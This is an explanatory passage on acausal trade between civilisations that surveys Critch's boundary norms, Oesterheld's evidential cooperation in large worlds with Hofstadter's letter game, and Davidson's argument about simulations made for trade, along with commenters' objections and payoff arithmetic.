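Critch expects civilisations to agree on norms as well as trades. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border. One such norm is that aliens should obtain our consent before visiting Earth. Any reflective civilisation could arrive at such a norm and expect others to do the same, and Critch thinks human moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically, so he doesn't present them as a solution to AI safety.

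Some commenters on *Acausal normalcy* doubted that arguments would replace simulations. One replied that each method probably has diminishing returns, so a civilisation would use both. Simulations needn't contain further simulations, since the simulator can insert a stored result wherever the simulated civilisation would run one. Like memoisation, this saves computation, but it works only if the stored result is close to what the inner simulation would have shown. Another commenter suggested a coarse simulation of all civilisations together, much as economists predict an economy without modelling every person.

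A reply to that suggestion questioned whether such regularities exist and argued that trade with arbitrary partners requires a complete and perfectly accurate simulation. If so, two equally powerful civilisations can't trade by simulating each other, and a weaker one would need some other way to predict a stronger partner.

One commenter objected that searching for proofs is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend the results on FairBots far beyond simple games. FairBots also have each other's source code, which distant civilisations don't. The same commenter pointed out that human reflection may miss what matters to others. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we know nothing about, and we would be breaking an important norm without realising it.

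Another commenter asked why civilisations would adopt norms instead of combining all their goals into one and pursuing it. Critch answered that combining goals requires norms too. The civilisations would have to decide whose goals to include, how to weigh them, and what to do about a civilisation that had exaggerated its preferences to gain influence.

Norms reduce the work of finding out what others want, but they make the fourth condition harder to meet. If distant civilisations respect our boundaries because civilisations in general respect theirs, we get the benefit whether or not we follow the norm. The same is true of Armstrong's unusual ruler and of a defector whose counterpart predicts only its type. Each civilisation therefore needs some further reason to keep Critch's norms.

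A different proposal, from an online discussion of acausal trade, uses small contracts. Two civilisations each let the same short program decide one narrow matter, so each only has to predict what that program will do. A sceptic asked how anyone could tell that a huge and complicated agent would really obey the program. The proposal's defender answered that a civilisation should decide whether to obey the program without taking its own situation into account, as an updateless agent would. This explains why a civilisation might obey, but not how a distant partner could tell that it will.

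### Cooperating with agents that reason alike

Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on similarity between agents instead of simulation. Oesterheld introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), using a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can reply "C" to give every other participant $2, or "D" to get $5. They can't communicate, and Hofstadter tells them in the letter that he chose them because they think about strange problems like this one in similar ways.

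Replying D earns a participant $5 more than replying C, whatever the others do. But each participant gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D. Hofstadter argued that people who reason alike will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it. He called this superrationality.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a participant's choice of C is evidence about how the others think, and raises the probability that each of them chooses C by $d$. She then expects $38d$ more dollars from them and gives up $5, so C is better if $d$ is above about 13 percentage points. With a million other participants, 0.00025 percentage points would be enough.

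Oesterheld applies this to a universe, or a collection of universes, so large that many distant agents reason as we do. Imagine someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy and artistically rich society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other goals. An agent who cares mainly about art may live in a world full of interesting things and a good deal of misery, and face the opposite choice. If the two think alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence that the second will be generous too.

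This changes the fourth condition: the partner doesn't have to predict anything, because the agent's choice is evidence about the partner's choice even if neither has modelled the other individually. Oesterheld adds in his *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* that nobody has to verify that the other side helped, just as two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't need to check on each other.

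An agent doesn't have to be repaid by the agent it helps. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. If each helps the agent whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. Alice's decision to follow this rule is evidence that Bob will follow it and help her, so she has a reason to help Charlie even if Charlie can do nothing for her.

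Similarity could also break the deadlock in which nobody models anybody. If agents decide alike, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose compares a gain of 0.15 per candidate if everyone models with 0 if nobody does. An agent that follows causal decision theory doesn't have this reason to start modelling.

Modelling the others too closely can prevent this kind of cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a participant is about to post her C when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost perfect, tells her that 18 of the other 19 will reply D. Her choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so she switches to D. All the others have heard similar predictions and reasoned in the same way. Even if he had told everyone that all the others would cooperate, each would have had the same reason to defect.

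The agent that simulated its predictor in Newcomb's problem lost money for a similar reason, and Oesterheld's remedy is again to commit to a policy in advance. A civilisation that can't do this might be better off not simulating its potential partners, even if simulation took no resources.

Evidential cooperation doesn't remove the first two conditions, since agents still have to estimate who exists and what they value. Oesterheld argues that everyone should ideally pursue the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' goals, and that biological and cultural evolution offer at least weak evidence about what those goals are. One broad estimate can cover many partners, so agents need to do little modelling per partner. But cooperators can't help agents that care only about their own part of the universe.

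Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) develops mathematical models of such cooperation. It also describes how efforts to spread one's own moral values may cancel out if similar agents elsewhere, with different values, are likely to do the same.

### Is similarity enough?

Causal decision theorists reject the whole argument, because an agent's choice has no effect on distant agents. Their view is common among philosophers. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Supporters reply that even someone who thinks it unlikely that distant agents' choices count should act as if they do, because the stakes are so much higher in that case. But the advice then depends on a theory the person mostly disbelieves.

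The similarity may also be too weak. Oesterheld doubts that real agents often resemble each other as closely as Hofstadter's participants do. He thinks the argument matters little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. For distant agents, he relies on there being very many of them. If a box contains a million balls and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, some are almost certainly blue, provided the chances are independent. If a single common factor decides whether all the balls are blue or none are, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none are. Likewise, if an agent has a small chance of resembling everyone and a large chance of resembling nobody, it probably resembles nobody, however many other agents there are.

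A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, comparing evidential cooperation with Critch's norms, said that evidential cooperation needs no simulations but works only with agents whose decisions depend on one's own. Groups of agents may reason so differently that they cooperate only within their own group. If an advanced civilisation already knows what we will do, its choice may also no longer give it evidence about ours.

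It may also be unclear what counts as cooperating. In Hofstadter's game everyone has the same two options, but civilisations have different resources and opportunities, and they may disagree about what doing nothing would mean. Some researchers think this makes evidential cooperation irrelevant in practice. Others suggest that agents could all make the same general commitment to benefit the values of those who cooperate, and leave the details until they know more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, includes work from as recently as 2025 in its *Overview* of research on evidential cooperation, but says there that it doesn't currently treat the subject as a priority.

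### Civilisations that simulate each other

In a 2026 forum post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, the researcher Tom Davidson argued that a civilisation looking for trading partners would want to simulate a period like ours, just before people can make binding long-term deals. The simulation would show who holds power after artificial general intelligence arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Others might simulate the same period for entertainment or social science, but they could sell what they learned to neighbours interested in trade.

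If such a market existed, it would weaken the deadlock. In the earlier example, a modelling cost of 0.1 made trade worthwhile only if more than 40 per cent of agents modelled others. If buying the information reduced the cost to 0.02, that threshold would fall to 8 per cent.

Participants in the discussion doubted parts of this. People often produce information that others could use without ever selling it. Simulations made for entertainment might favour dramatic outcomes, which would make them less useful to traders. Someone might also run a simulation once all the important deals were settled. Participants also objected, more basically, that nobody has a decision theory free of serious flaws, so nobody can be very sure that acausal trade makes sense. Even if it does, the simulators may not accept it, or the transaction costs may be too high.

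One reply was that several decision theories appear to favour trade without contact, and that simulation can give even causal decision theorists a reason to trade. A civilisation that suspects it is in a simulation has a causal reason to please whoever is running it. If pleasing the simulator means giving up 10 units of value for a reward of 1,000, a chance of just over 1 per cent of being in such a simulation is enough to justify it.

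The most specific disagreement was about the number of civilisations. There may be far too many to simulate them all, so each could only study a sample and infer what the rest are like. A civilisation could then give nothing and still benefit from others that had never simulated it. If enough did this, trade would break down.

A participant answered that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. Civilisations could therefore reward only those they see being generous to the civilisations they simulate. Suppose each simulates $k$ others and a fraction $f$ follow this rule. A civilisation that follows it pays $sk$ for its simulations, gives 10 to each of about $fk$ civilisations and receives 15 from about the same number. Its average payoff is

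$$15fk - 10fk - sk = k(5f - s).$$

The condition is again that $s$ is below $5f$, but $f$ could now be close to 1, because a civilisation doesn't have to find partners that happen to have simulated it. Civilisations that follow the rule give nothing to a free rider, since they can see that it gives nothing.

However, the rule makes each simulation take more computation, because the simulator also has to run some of the simulated civilisation's own simulations to see how it treats those it simulates. If every civilisation ran a million simulations, two levels would take a trillion and three would take $10^{18}$. Checking only one simulation at each level would avoid this branching, but the chain would still need a way to end.

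The participant also suggested that when a simulated civilisation runs its own simulation, the simulator could insert its own universe there, which would guarantee trade in both directions. This would avoid simulating a third civilisation. But the simulator can't show its partner a decision it hasn't made yet. It would have to show an existing commitment, or sometimes give without checking what the partner does, as a grounded FairBot does. The simulator would also learn only how the partner would treat it if the partner simulated it. The real partner chooses its own sample, which may never include the simulator, so any reward would have to come from other civilisations that follow the same rule.
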